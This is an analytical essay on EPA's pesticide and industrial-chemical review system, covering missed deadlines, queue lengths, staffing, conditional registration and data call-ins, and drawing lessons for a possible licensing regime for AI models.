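### What EPA decided in fiscal 2025

In fiscal 2025, EPA finished 1,731 decisions on applications that carry a fee and missed the legal deadline on 65 percent of them. It missed the deadline on 83 percent of decisions for conventional pesticides, the synthetic chemicals that make up most of the queue. The missed-deadline rate was 85 percent for disinfectants and other antimicrobial products and 62 percent for biopesticides, which come from natural sources such as bacteria.

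| Type of application | Decisions | Clock (days) | Average time (days) | Longest time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New food-use ingredient, reduced risk | 8 | 548 | 1,509 | 1,858 |
| New use of a registered pesticide | 29 | 475 | 875 | 2,742 |
| New product similar to a registered one | 92 | 122 | 290 | 1,230 |
| Amendment to a registered product | 51 | 122 | 340 | 821 |
| Letter certifying a registration | 408 | 30 | 19 | 195 |

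The first row covers reduced-risk ingredients because EPA completed no decisions on standard new food ingredients that year, although it had 26 pending. Reduced-risk pesticides are supposed to move through review faster than others, but their average time would be nearly twice even the new 27-month limit.

The delays on small requests are more worrying for AI, because developers would send a regulator many more updates than new models. EPA's reviews of products that closely resemble ones already on the market should take four months but took more than nine. This suggests that simple requests do not automatically get quick answers.

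The total looks better than it is because it includes 408 certification letters from EPA, which require almost no scientific review. Companies use these letters to prove to foreign authorities that a product is registered in the United States. Without the miscellaneous category that contains them, the share of late decisions rises from 65 to 80 percent.

EPA did not deny any application in fiscal 2025. It closed 18 as "do not grant," which ends the fee-paying action but leaves the application open, often so that the company can send more information. Most of these had missing or faulty data, and EPA listed a concern about people's exposure for only one. Companies withdrew another 106 applications. Some of them may have expected a refusal, but EPA's figures do not include the reasons.

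So the agency hardly ever rejects a pesticide, but companies face demands for more evidence and long waits. This offers little support for critics' fear that officials would reject useful AI models on a hunch, but considerable support for their fear of delay.

At the end of the year, 2,310 applications were pending. EPA counts 1,247 of them as backlog, meaning they were past their deadline, only 24 fewer than the year before. EPA reports 622 decisions on time and 1,118 late, which adds up to 1,740, nine more than its stated total. All nine are in the miscellaneous category, so the error barely changes the share of decisions that were late.

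### Renegotiated deadlines

In fiscal 2013, 98.8 percent of EPA's decisions met their "original or extended" due date, according to the agency's *Implementing the Pesticide Registration Improvement Act* (2014). The extended dates were later deadlines that EPA and the applicant had agreed on, so if EPA needed another six months and the company consented, the decision still counted as on time.

EPA completed 2,084 decisions in fiscal 2013. It extended the deadline for 313 of them and missed the agreed date on another 25, so about 84 percent met the original deadline. The on-time rate is 98.8 percent if decisions that met an extended deadline are included. EPA extended deadlines most often for the hardest applications. It did so for two-thirds of its decisions on new ingredients and 40 percent of those on new uses, but for about 13 percent of those on new products.

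Extensions had been more common before that. EPA renegotiated the deadlines for 31 percent of the decisions it completed in fiscal 2010, 24 percent in 2011 and 25 percent in 2012. The share fell to 15 percent in 2013, mostly because EPA began counting certification letters, which became a fee category that year and never needed extensions. Without the letters, the 2013 figure is about 21 percent.

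An applicant had little reason to refuse an extension, since refusing would not speed up the science. But companies complained that they could not predict when a review would end, and in 2022 Congress limited extensions to two situations. EPA and the applicant can now agree on a later date if the reviewer needs new information that the company cannot supply in time, or if public comments raise significant issues that EPA cannot address in time. EPA began cutting back on renegotiation in the spring of 2023. Of the decisions it completed in fiscal 2025, 52, or 3 percent, had a renegotiated date, and some of those dates were agreed before the new rules.

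The new limits explain part of the fall in EPA's on-time rate from 98.8 percent to about 35 percent. Counting the 2013 extensions as late would have lowered that year's rate by 15 points, so the change in accounting accounts for roughly a quarter of the drop. The rest is a real decline. Excluding miscellaneous requests in both years, the share of decisions that missed the original deadline rose from about a fifth to four-fifths.

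The old rules could easily have hidden this. As the work slowed, EPA and the companies would probably have agreed on more and more extensions, and the agency could have kept reporting that nearly everything was on time.

### How long the queue is

Averages for completed decisions leave out applications that are still waiting. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives an estimate that includes them. The average time in a queue equals the number waiting divided by the rate at which they leave. If 20 people are in a post office and the clerks serve 10 an hour, the average customer spends two hours there. The clerks can serve customers in any order, but the length of the queue has to stay fairly steady.

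EPA had 2,310 applications pending and completed 1,731 in the year. At that rate, clearing the queue would take about 16 months. The queue stayed nearly steady because EPA received a little over 1,900 applications and companies withdrew some of those it didn't complete.

The average wait hides large differences between categories. For conventional pesticides, 1,696 applications were pending and EPA completed 710 in a year, so clearing the queue at that rate would take about 29 months. The same calculation gives 15 months for biopesticides, 10 months for antimicrobials and six weeks for miscellaneous requests.

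The estimate for miscellaneous requests is close to the measured average of about seven weeks. But the conventional pesticide decisions that EPA completed in fiscal 2025 took about 17 months on average, a year less than the 29 months that Little's law predicts. The most likely explanation is that reviewers finished easier applications while harder ones stayed in the queue. In the main category for new uses, EPA had 213 decisions pending and completed 29 in the year. At that pace it would need more than seven years to clear them, although fiscal 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that relied on EPA's published averages could wait much longer than it expected.

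If opponents of licensing are roughly right that an AI model lasts 10 to 15 months, the average model would be obsolete before it left a queue like EPA's. The wait for conventional pesticides would be two or three times the model's lifespan. Opponents are right that a badly overloaded regulator would cause this problem. Such delays do less harm to pesticides because companies sell the same ingredient for decades.

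Whether an AI regulator would be overloaded depends on what it had to review. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator that reviewed only major new models would receive a tiny fraction of EPA's 1,900 applications a year. But developers change their models almost weekly. If a dozen models needed approval for every weekly update, the regulator would receive more than 600 applications a year and soon have a queue of its own.

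Little's law also explains why a deadline does little by itself. The wait gets shorter only if fewer applications arrive or reviewers finish more of them. A shorter legal deadline causes neither unless it leads Congress to pay for more reviewers or EPA to work differently.

### Why EPA fell behind

#### Money and staff

Companies' fees have historically paid for about a third of the pesticide program, and Congress pays for the rest. To stop Congress from using the fees as an excuse to cut its own share, PRIA forbids EPA to collect application fees if the annual appropriation falls below $166 million. In fiscal 2025 Congress appropriated only about $138 million but passed language that let EPA collect the fees anyway. *PRIA Coalition Update* (Flanagan 2026), a presentation for the trade groups that pay the fees, lists $134.3 million for 2025 and $134.5 million for 2026. The industry wants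 Congress to fund its regulator at the full $166 million.

The pesticide office's staff fell from the equivalent of 809 full-time employees in fiscal 2005 to 495 in 2018, then rose to 553 in 2025. During fiscal 2025 the office hired 87 people and lost 98. The Registration Division, which handles conventional pesticides, hired 11 and lost 22, out of a staff of about 100. EPA moved 112 people from elsewhere in the agency to help with pesticide work.

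Staffing cannot be the whole explanation. In fiscal 2013 the office had 579 employees, only about 5 percent more than in 2025, but it completed 1,039 decisions on conventional pesticides, compared with 710 in 2025. Demand does not explain the change either, because applications have fallen each year since peaking around 2020 during a pandemic rush. It seems that either each decision takes more work than it used to, or staff are spending more of their time on something else.

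#### More work for each decision

One possible cause of the delay is the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure their decisions do not threaten the survival of protected plants and animals. A spray that drifts off a field may reach many such species, so EPA has to work out where and how growers must limit its use. *AAPCO Meeting* (Messina, 2026), a presentation by the director of the pesticide office, lists a national strategy for insecticides, a planned one for fungicides, about 200 maps of areas where limits may apply, and an app to help farmers follow the rules. EPA's staffing tables don't list this work separately, so its share of the delay is uncertain.

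The 2022 law also added duties, including a program for bilingual labels. About 103 full-time staff were re-examining older pesticides, work that had its own deadline in October 2026. An AI regulator would probably be given extra duties in the same way, since legislators tend to give existing agencies new jobs and do not always provide more money.

#### Incomplete applications and weak screening

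The consulting firm Censeo looked for the causes inside the agency in a process review for EPA (2025), which the 2022 law required. Censeo examined more than 100 documents, interviewed nearly 80 EPA staff and company representatives, and found that the early screens meant to keep out poor applications were not working.

The contractors who do the 21-day check often receive applications late because of fee problems or crashes in the computer system for submissions. On day 21 the software moves each application to the next stage, even if the check isn't finished. EPA's reviewers then start work without knowing what the contractors have looked at, and they cannot ask directly because all messages have to go through a contracting officer. By the time a reviewer finds a serious gap, the period for rejecting the application has often passed.

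The annual figures are consistent with this account. For conventional pesticides in fiscal 2025, EPA counted 142 applications that passed the technical screen, 33 that failed and 744 whose screen was not completed. Across all pesticide types, staff completed the screen for 575 applications, half as many as in fiscal 2013. Some of the missing screens are not a problem, because requests with very short deadlines skip the screen. Of the applications screened, 30 percent failed, and the failure rate for biopesticides was more than half. Many companies are evidently submitting poor applications.

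EPA rejects very few weak applications. In fiscal 2025, only 15 applications were rejected or withdrawn during the technical screen, and just one at the 21-day check for missing content. Staff told Censeo that a rejection needs approval from several levels of management, and that managers rarely support one. Their reluctance is understandable, since the company has paid a large fee and may complain. But a weak application then takes up reviewers' time for months and delays the applications behind it. Companies in the industry's coalition say they want EPA to be able to reject poor submissions, presumably because other companies' poor submissions delay their own.

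Censeo found that 85 percent of the applications it analyzed from fiscal 2024 were late and that the average one took nearly twice its allotted time. But its breakdown shows rates below 85 percent in all three groups, with 69 percent late among applications with the shortest allotted times, 80 percent in the middle group and 83 percent in the group with the longest. An overall rate can't be higher than the rate in every group, so either many applications fell outside the three groups or there is an error somewhere. The general picture still agrees with EPA's own figures.

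Some remedies would cost little. EPA could give companies the checklists that its reviewers use. The FDA's fully automated check tells applicants within an hour whether a submission is in order, and most of EPA's check consists of similar questions, such as whether the documents are in English. Censeo made 79 recommendations and estimated that they could raise efficiency by 10 to 25 percent a year and clear the backlog in under five years. This forecast may be generous, since the consultants were predicting the effects of their own advice.

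#### Thousands of minor filings

Many changes to a pesticide's registration, such as a small change in the formula or a corrected address, need no application fee, but EPA still has to process the filings. EPA began fiscal 2025 with a backlog of nearly 13,000, received 4,300 new ones, completed 10,830 and ended with around 9,000 overdue.

If EPA completed 6,500 more filings than it received, the backlog should have fallen by more than the 4,000 or so that it did. Filings that were pending but not yet overdue could account for the difference, though EPA does not explain it. Another EPA table gives 2,052 pending amendments in total, but the figures for the individual divisions add up to 1,362.

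The shrinking backlog that officials have publicized is a poor guide to the speed of important decisions. Alex Dunn, who heads CropLife America, the pesticide manufacturers' association, praised the reduction in a 2026 Agri-Pulse interview but noted that much of the backlog consists of clerical matters. An agency under pressure to show progress may well clear the easiest work first.

#### Applications that wait after the science is done

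Dunn also told Agri-Pulse that EPA's scientists had finished with more than 80 overdue applications that still had no decision, including some for new weedkillers that other countries had approved. Andrew Walmsley, who represents distributors and makers of farm chemicals, thought the delay was partly due to the Make America Healthy Again movement, which opposes many pesticides and has influence in the Trump administration. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency follows the science and was approving products every day.

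The companies making these claims have money at stake. The Center for Food Safety, which often sues EPA, replied that some of the products deserved a stricter assessment and others should not be approved at all. Its science director, Bill Freese, said one of the weedkillers, epyrifenacil, causes liver tumors in rodents. Still, if dozens of finished reviews are waiting for a signature, hiring more scientists will not speed them up. Castro's worry about political interference applies here, and a deadline without consequences does little to protect applicants from it.

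#### How many people it would take

In its second study, a workforce assessment for EPA (2026), Censeo estimated that the office would need 556 to 732 staff to handle new work on time. It counted 532 staff, slightly fewer than EPA did. The low estimate assumes that applications keep declining and that EPA adopts all 79 of Censeo's recommendations.

EPA would also need temporary staff to clear its backlog. More than 12,000 items were past their due dates in December 2025, including minor filings and re-examinations of older pesticides. Clearing them by the end of fiscal 2029 would take up to 521 temporary staff, nearly doubling the office, although another passage in the same assessment gives a range of 391 to 488. About two-thirds of the effort would go to the older pesticides. If EPA dealt only with new applications and minor filings, it would need about 162 temporary staff.

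These estimates are rough because EPA does not record how many hours its staff spend on each application. Censeo instead used averages from the division directors, who have an interest in showing that they need more people. Still, the gap between the two kinds of hiring shows that even a slightly understaffed agency can, over some years, build up a backlog that takes hundreds of people to clear. Staffing an AI regulator properly at the start would be much cheaper than hiring people to clear its backlog later.

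### The queue for new industrial chemicals

EPA also reviews new industrial chemicals, such as solvents and the ingredients of plastics, under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A company has to notify EPA before it makes a new chemical, and the agency has 90 days to review the notice, with limited extensions. Until 2016, the company could go ahead if EPA did nothing by the deadline. Congress then required EPA to make a decision on every new chemical, which made the notification system much closer to licensing.

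EPA is slow here as well. According to *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, a review by Prero, Culleen and colleagues, lawyers who work on chemical regulation, EPA completed 135 reviews in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before, and the backlog grew by 19. The average review took several years. EPA restricted 84 percent of the chemicals it decided on in some way, so most companies waited for an approval that came with conditions.

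EPA made 18 decisions on chemicals submitted in fiscal 2025, and these took less than six months on average. Prero and colleagues see this as a promising sign. But a chemical submitted and decided within the same fiscal year cannot have waited more than twelve months, so the average was bound to be short. It leaves out the chemicals submitted that year that are still waiting.

EPA also misses its deadlines for reviewing industrial chemicals, even though that program has a much smaller queue and simpler categories. This weakens the argument that pesticide reviews run late because of the program's size and complexity. But both programs belong to the same part of EPA and depend on the same Congress for money, so they are hardly independent evidence that every licensing system misses its deadlines.

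### Whether deadlines make reviews worse

If an AI regulator had strict deadlines, its staff might approve models they had not properly examined. The best-known evidence concerns drugs. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return works to target dates. Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote *An FDA for AI?* with Carson Ezell, studied the effects with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market.

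FDA staff disputed the result, and the journal published a correction to the study, so the size of the effect is in doubt. It is also unclear whether the deadline caused the effect. A drug with worrying data takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline undecided. Such drugs might have caused more problems afterwards even if the FDA had spent another year reviewing them.

Pesticide deadlines seem to work differently, because EPA does not let them force a decision. In 2013 it extended the deadlines for difficult applications, often because data were missing or a risk was unresolved, and now it misses them. This protects the quality of the full review, but the early screens have worsened. When the software moves an application forward on day 21 before the check is finished, the deadline does the kind of damage that Carpenter and his colleagues worried about.

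A slow review does not guarantee a careful one either. EPA registered two new ingredients, cyclobutrifluram and isocycloseram, in November 2025, and by March 2026 Messina listed lawsuits against both. The Center for Food Safety also argues that EPA has still not studied how some of the chemicals in applications that have been waiting for years might act together. Many of the late applications spent much of their time in a queue, which did not improve the science.

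## Approval before the evidence is complete: conditional registration

Kevin Hassett suggested that AI might have to be "proven safe" before release, which is a stricter rule than the one for pesticides. Since 1978, EPA has been able to approve a pesticide while some required studies are still missing. A company with a conditional registration can start selling at once, but it has to send the missing studies by a set date or risk losing its registration. EPA has approved thousands of products this way, so premarket review does not have to wait for complete evidence. But once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry with the studies, and for decades EPA could not say how many had arrived.

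### Why Congress changed the law

In 1972 Congress rewrote FIFRA so that EPA could register a pesticide only if it had enough data to show that the product would not cause unreasonable harm. The data required depended on the science of the day, and the list of required studies kept growing. EPA's *Conditional Pesticide Registration* explains the resulting problem with two imaginary products. EPA registered product A when it required fewer studies. Another company later applied to sell product B, which was identical. EPA had to reject product B because it lacked the newer studies, even though product A lacked them too and was still on sale.

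The rule did little for safety, since farmers could still buy product A, and it shielded A's maker from competition. Congress could have pulled product A from the market until the new studies were finished, but that would probably have removed many pesticides that farmers relied on. In 1978 it instead added section 3(c)(7) to FIFRA, which lets EPA register product B on condition that its maker eventually supplies or cites the same data as everyone else. Congress also allowed conditional approval of new uses and new active ingredients.

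The episode partly supports critics who say licensing protects large companies, because insisting on complete evidence did protect established products. A licensing law for AI could repeat the mistake if it required the latest safety tests for a startup's new model but let an older model with the same abilities stay on sale without them.

### The three routes

EPA can grant a conditional registration in three situations, and it has to reach a different finding in each.

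**Similar products.** Suppose several companies sell the same spray for apple moths, and EPA has ordered them all to study its effects on fish. Another company can register its own version before the study is finished, but it must supply or cite the study by the same deadline as its competitors. EPA must first find that the product and its use are identical or substantially similar to something already registered, or differ only in ways that would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable harm. It must also find that the approval itself would not significantly increase that risk. These approvals are fairly common because EPA keeps asking for new studies of old ingredients.

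**New uses.** If the maker of the apple spray wants to sell it for lettuce as well, EPA can approve the new use before the data on the ingredient itself are complete. But the agency must have satisfactory data about the use on lettuce and find that adding lettuce would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable harm. According to GAO, EPA's rules don't allow this kind of approval while the agency is investigating whether the pesticide in people's food is dangerous.

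**New active ingredients.** The requirements are stricter here because EPA has no registered product to compare with. The agency must have imposed the data requirement so recently that the company has not had time to do the study. EPA must also find that using the pesticide in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm and is in the public interest. The approval lasts only as long as the company reasonably needs to produce the data, and the results must not reach the danger levels set in EPA's regulations.

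EPA usually cannot refuse to register a pesticide because it isn't needed. The public-interest finding is an exception, which lets EPA deny a conditional registration for a new ingredient if it offers the public too little. Congress evidently thought that people should get something in return for bearing the extra uncertainty.

For similar products and new uses, EPA considers only the risk that the approval would add, which makes the decision quicker. EPA reviews the full data on older ingredients one chemical at a time, in order of priority, according to its rule as reprinted on CustomsMobile. A company selling a copy does not have to wait for its ingredient's turn. But if the original turns out to be dangerous, the copies will be too, and there may be many of them by then.

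A regulator could treat small updates to an AI model similarly, by asking whether the new version is significantly riskier than the one already on sale. A new frontier model would be more like a new active ingredient, and the regulator would have to decide whether it was safe to use while the remaining tests went on. If Carpenter and Ezell are right that nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, the regulator would find it very hard to honestly conclude that the model was safe.

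### What the auditors could not find out

In 2010 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked EPA how many conditional registrations it had granted and whether the companies had sent the missing data. EPA's figures showed more than 3,200 products that had been conditional for at least 15 years, about 2,100 of them for 20. Conditions normally run for one to four years. In an internal review in March 2011, EPA counted 16,156 active registrations, of which 11,205, or 69 percent, were conditional. Taken at face value, that count meant most American pesticides were on sale without all the evidence the law required.

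EPA told GAO that the count was too high, and GAO agreed that it was unreliable. The database still listed products as conditional after their makers had sent every study. EPA staff had also used the term for approvals with any kind of condition, such as a stronger warning on the label or a study of how well the product keeps in storage. They had little training on when to use the term, and managers rarely checked. The database could not produce the summary reports that might have shown managers how often staff were using it.

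EPA said that the wrongly labeled approvals were lawful under other parts of FIFRA, but GAO could not verify this. EPA also argued on its website that the overwhelming majority of approvals labeled conditional were not really conditional. However, it included copies of registered products in that majority, and the law expressly allows EPA to approve those conditionally. So 69 percent is too high, but nobody knows by how much. Finding out required reading the paper file for each product, which EPA staff were doing for all 16,000 in 2013.

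GAO could not determine how many of the missing studies had arrived, or how many of those EPA had reviewed. Twenty product managers each managed about 800 registrations. They had no written instructions for tracking overdue data and relied on spreadsheets, electronic reminders, handwritten notes and memory. If a manager retired, a replacement might not know which companies still owed studies. EPA's system could not flag missed deadlines, which GAO thought might encourage some companies to delay submitting their studies.

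EPA officials thought that routine work caught most missing studies. Companies often sent studies in good faith, and a missing one might be noticed when a company asked to change a label, when a state registered the product, or when EPA re-examined the pesticide. GAO considered these checks too haphazard. A new ingredient might not be re-examined until many years after the studies were due. GAO had also reported in 1986 that EPA had no system for monitoring this data, and EPA had replied that it was developing one.

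EPA officials told GAO that data required under conditional registrations had sometimes led them to make small changes to a registration, but they could not recall a case in which the data led them to cancel one. The lack of cancellations is weak evidence about whether EPA's early judgments were sound, because the agency often does not know whether a study has arrived and so would find few reasons to cancel a registration even if those judgments were wrong.

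### The disputed pesticides

NRDC's *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess*, written in response to the GAO audit, concentrates on four chemicals. EPA's tracking table, *Status of Conditional Registrations* (2022), shows what happened to each. NRDC wanted EPA to cancel every conditional registration that lacked toxicity data and to reserve conditional registration for public health crises.

#### Clothianidin and acetamiprid

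Clothianidin is a neonicotinoid, one of a family of insecticides that scientists have linked to bee deaths. EPA registered it in May 2003 on seven conditions, including a field test on pollinators due three years later. EPA received the test in August 2006, ten weeks late, and the table lists the condition as satisfied. In 2013, however, NRDC still counted clothianidin among the pesticides with missing toxicity data. The dispute is about whether the test was good enough. "Satisfied" means that EPA accepted a study as meeting the condition, even if the study left the main question open.

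EPA registered acetamiprid, another neonicotinoid, in March 2002. The company submitted a honeybee study in 2003, about two months after the deadline. GAO found that EPA had still not reviewed it in 2012, so most of the delay was the agency's.

#### Foramsulfuron

According to GAO, EPA discovered in 2012 that it had never received two studies, due in December 2004, of how the weedkiller foramsulfuron affects land and water plants. But EPA's table lists the requirement for plant studies as satisfied by documents the company sent in 2000 and 2001, before EPA registered the chemical. The two accounts give different registration dates, so they may concern different products. EPA may also have later decided that the older studies were good enough. Either way, the question seems to have gone unnoticed until EPA re-examined the chemical ten years later.

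#### Nanosilver

Nanosilver consists of tiny silver particles that kill bacteria. Manufacturers put it in clothing and plastics, partly to prevent odors. NRDC considered odor prevention a poor reason to accept unknown risks. EPA registered HeiQ's nanosilver product for textiles in December 2011. The table lists 40 conditions, including some that EPA added later. By September 2022, nearly 11 years after approval, HeiQ had satisfied nine, EPA had dropped ten as unnecessary, and 21 were still open.

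In August 2015 HeiQ asked EPA to waive 17 of the studies. EPA refused every request, though it later decided that one of the studies was unnecessary. In 2018 the company sent new data on five of the others, which were still under review in 2022. EPA rejected the company's water flea study and asked for another, and the company then requested a waiver. Tests on birds and fish were on hold until EPA had the results for water fleas and aquatic plants. The company could therefore postpone several later tests by delaying one early one, and EPA's slow reviews added to the delay. The table does not list the registration as canceled.

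EPA registered a second nanosilver product, from NanoSilva, in May 2015 with 30 conditions, some not due until 2019. NRDC sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the registration. EPA had argued that the product was in the public interest because manufacturers would use it in place of ordinary silver, reducing the amount of silver that ends up in the environment. The court found that EPA had assumed this switch without evidence. The public-interest finding can therefore limit registration, but enforcing it took a lawsuit, and the registration had stood for two years by the time the court ruled.

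#### A weedkiller with no studies at all

One case in the table is arguably worse than any of these. EPA registered the weedkiller ethametsulfuron-methyl in April 2001 on 11 conditions, including tests on fish and several kinds of plants. The studies were due in April 2005. The table lists no submission for any of them, yet the products stayed registered until February 2013, almost eight years after the deadline.

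### EPA's answer

EPA responded to the audit in April 2014 by publishing the first version of its table of every new active ingredient it had conditionally registered since fiscal 2000. EPA's *Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page Now Available* (2014) reported that the "vast majority" of companies had sent their data and that EPA had finished reviewing it. It also cited a 2012 analysis in which EPA found that none of the conditional registrations it examined had led to unreasonable harm, and that the missing studies confirmed the original decisions when they came in.

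This is only partly reassuring. EPA was checking its own decisions, and the announcement does not give the number of products it examined. The agency could also compare its original judgment with the new data only where the data had arrived, so the comparison left out the pesticides that worried the critics most, those with studies still missing.

The table doesn't cover everything in dispute. It leaves out similar products and new uses, which make up most conditional registrations. EPA considers these low-risk and can track many of their missing studies through the orders it sends to makers of existing products.

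### How many conditions companies met on time

The newest edition of the table is from October 2023. On its web page for the table, EPA describes the uncompleted requirements as few. The table lists due dates and arrival dates but no totals. The figures below come from a hand count of the first 54 of the 68 pages in the September 2022 edition. Those pages cover roughly 700 conditions, and the counts may be off by a few.

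| Outcome by September 2022 | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Study arrived by the due date | 177 |
| Study arrived up to a week late | 40 |
| Study arrived more than a week late | 164 |
| Some of the studies arrived late | 24 |
| Still open | 29 |
| EPA waived or dropped the requirement | 72 |
| Product canceled | 58 |
| Court threw out the registration | 30 |
| Dates missing, so lateness is unclear | 103 |
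| Total | 697 |

EPA's claim holds up in one respect, because only 29 conditions, or 4 percent, were still open, and 21 of those were for HeiQ's nanosilver. Companies did much worse on timeliness, which the table lets us judge for 434 conditions, the 405 with both dates and the 29 still open. In exactly half of these, the company sent a study more than a week late, sent part of the work late, or had not met the condition at all. The share rises to 59 percent if we count a study even one day late.

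Some delays were long. A test of whether the fungicide ingredient acibenzolar-S-methyl causes genetic mutations was due in August 2002 but arrived in May 2011. The makers of the fungicide metrafenone sent all 13 required items about two weeks early. EPA can extend deadlines, and the table may not show every extension, so some late studies probably had the agency's permission.

The 58 conditions on canceled products make the record look a little better than it was. The table lists no study for about 50 of them. Some companies withdrew a product soon enough that the data no longer mattered much, but others kept their registrations for years after the deadline. The nine studies on the weedkiller butafenacil were due in September 2006, and the company had submitted none when its products were canceled in July 2007.

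Conditions also vary in importance. For the fungicide fluoxastrobin, EPA asked about the weather during the growing seasons when the company ran its field trials. But EPA registered the weedkiller cyhalofop-butyl in 2002 before receiving required cancer studies in rats and mice, which arrived almost three years later. For the fungicide fluazinam, EPA accepted a label instruction to wear a respirator in place of a study on the effects of inhaling the chemical. That is a sensible way to handle a gap in the evidence, because it reduces the risk without waiting for a study.

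The table has flaws, including two studies mistakenly listed as received in the year 1014. Seven of the ingredients have a conditional registration with no data requirement, which suggests that some of the mislabeling GAO found also affected new ingredients. EPA received some of the "missing" studies before it granted the registration, so the condition in those cases may have been there because the agency hadn't finished reviewing the studies, rather than because the data didn't exist.

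### What conditional approval gained and what it cost

Conditional approval let companies sell new pesticides years earlier than they otherwise could have. If EPA had waited for all of clothianidin's studies, for example, it could not have registered the insecticide until late 2006, more than three years after it did. A copy of an existing product might otherwise have had to wait until EPA reviewed the ingredient as a whole. Nobody seems to have measured the total time saved, but some of the industry, farm, consumer and state officials whom GAO surveyed said that conditional approval brought new technology to market faster. Others, also from varied groups, worried that it allowed the sale of products that EPA had not fully evaluated.

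Several of the problems came from poor record-keeping, which EPA could have fixed without slowing approvals. It could cancel a registration when a company ignored the conditions, but it often could not tell which companies had. Ethametsulfuron-methyl could stay registered for years after its deadline with no studies in the table. But tracking alone is not enough. EPA knew exactly which studies were missing for HeiQ's nanosilver and still had not obtained them after a decade.

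EPA has since improved its records. By May 2014 it had trained its staff and given conditional approvals their own codes in the database, according to EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014). By June 2024 it was tracking them with an automated system, and GAO closed the last of its recommendations, 38 years after first reporting the problem. In its fiscal 2025 report, EPA said it uses the table to make sure companies send data on time and to cancel products when they don't.

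EPA has also largely stopped granting conditional approval to new active ingredients, the riskiest kind. In the fall of 2010, managers began meeting every quarter to check whether proposed conditions on new ingredients were justified, and the number of such approvals fell. The latest one in the first 54 pages of the table dates from September 2016. By 2024, EPA had told GAO that it no longer used conditional approval for new active ingredients, though it still considered it important for new uses and new products. Reviews of new ingredients are very slow today. The loss of conditional approval may be part of the reason, but its effect can't be separated from the effects of staff shortages and work on endangered species.

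If AI models were conditionally approved under EPA's usual deadlines, many would be obsolete before the missing evidence arrived, so the threat of canceling their approval would be weak. A regulator could instead refuse to approve a developer's next model until the developer submitted the overdue tests on its current one. A regulator that reviewed only frontier models should also find the tests easier to track, because it would have a few dozen approvals to follow, whereas each of EPA's product managers had about 800.

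## Demanding evidence after approval: the data call-in

A conditional registration covers the studies EPA knew it wanted when it approved the product. Other doubts come up years later, when scientists invent a better test or notice a kind of harm nobody had looked for. EPA can then issue a data call-in, which requires the companies that sell the pesticide to supply new studies or face suspension.

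The call-in is one of several ways EPA can correct a mistake after approval. In an emergency, the agency can ban a product the same day, but reaching that decision can take many years. EPA ordered a thyroid study of the weedkiller Dacthal in 2013 and did not ban the product until 2024.

### From the notice to the suspension

Suppose six companies sell the same moth spray for apples, and new research suggests that chemicals of its type disturb hormones. EPA has no hormone study on file because it did not require one when the spray was new. Bergeson and Hutton (2005), two lawyers at a firm that specializes in chemical regulation, explain in their guide *FIFRA—Chemical Testing Issues* that EPA can issue a data call-in when new information suggests a risk the agency did not know about at registration, or when testing standards have changed.

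Under section 3(c)(2)(B) of FIFRA, EPA notifies every company that holds a registration for the pesticide. Each then has 90 days to show that it is taking "appropriate steps" to get the required data. A company can pay for the study itself, join with the others, ask for a waiver if the way people use its product makes the study unnecessary, or give up its registration.

All six companies need the study, but it only has to be done once, so each would prefer that another company paid. Companies that agree to share the cost have 60 days to settle the terms. If they can't agree by then, any of them can ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. A company that pays its share can use the study to support its own registration, and one that refuses to take part risks suspension.

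EPA sets a deadline for each study. Long-term toxicity tests can take up to four years, according to GAO (1986), so even a cooperative company may take years to submit its data. The call-in provision sets no deadline for EPA to review the results. GAO suggested that Congress consider deadlines for both the companies and the agency.

If a company does not do what the call-in requires, EPA can send it a notice of intent to suspend. In a May 2012 notice, EPA explained that the suspension would take effect automatically after 30 days. A company can prevent this by complying or by asking for a hearing. The law limits the hearing to whether the company failed to do what EPA required and whether EPA's plan for existing stocks is lawful, so the company cannot use it to argue that its product is safe or that the study was unnecessary. The law requires a decision within 75 days of the hearing request.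 If the company supplies the data later, EPA has to lift the suspension.

EPA can therefore suspend a pesticide because a study is missing, without proving that the pesticide harms anyone. The weakness is that EPA has to decide to send the notice, and the company can keep selling until EPA acts. The law requires a notice when a company ignores the 90-day deadline, but only allows one when a company has promised a study and not delivered it.

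Congress was stricter about debts between companies. Under *7 USC 136a*, if a company relies on a rival's study and then refuses to negotiate or arbitrate over payment, EPA must give it 15 days to respond and then cancel its registration without a hearing.

### Suspending or canceling a dangerous product

The call-in deals only with missing evidence. If the evidence exists and shows that a pesticide is too dangerous, EPA has to use section 6 of FIFRA instead and meet a higher standard of proof.

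| Action | What EPA has to find | Time needed if the company objects | Can sales continue meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for missing data | The company did not take the required steps | 75 days from the hearing request, by law | Yes |
| Cancellation | The product no longer meets the legal test | At least 18 months | Yes |
| Ordinary suspension | Serious harm is likely before a cancellation could finish | About four months | Yes |
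| Emergency suspension | Serious harm is likely even before a suspension hearing could finish | None | No |

The times for the last three come from EPA's emergency order on Dacthal in the Federal Register (2024). Cancellation is slow partly because the U.S. Code requires the agency to consider effects on farm production and food prices as well as health. The agency also normally has to consult the Secretary of Agriculture and a panel of scientific advisers before it issues the notice. The company can then ask for a formal hearing, and appeals can stretch the process to several years.

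*7 USC 136d* allows EPA to suspend a product during cancellation proceedings to prevent an "imminent hazard." Courts have told the agency to weigh how serious, immediate and probable the harm is, how good the information about it is, and how much the public benefits from the pesticide. An emergency suspension takes effect before any hearing, like a court's temporary restraining order. The company can then ask for a quick hearing or go to federal court. The order expires after 90 days if EPA has not begun to cancel the registration.

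### The duty to report harm

Section 6(a)(2) of FIFRA requires a company to give EPA new factual information about unreasonable adverse effects from its pesticide, without waiting for the agency to ask. This duty lasts as long as the registration.

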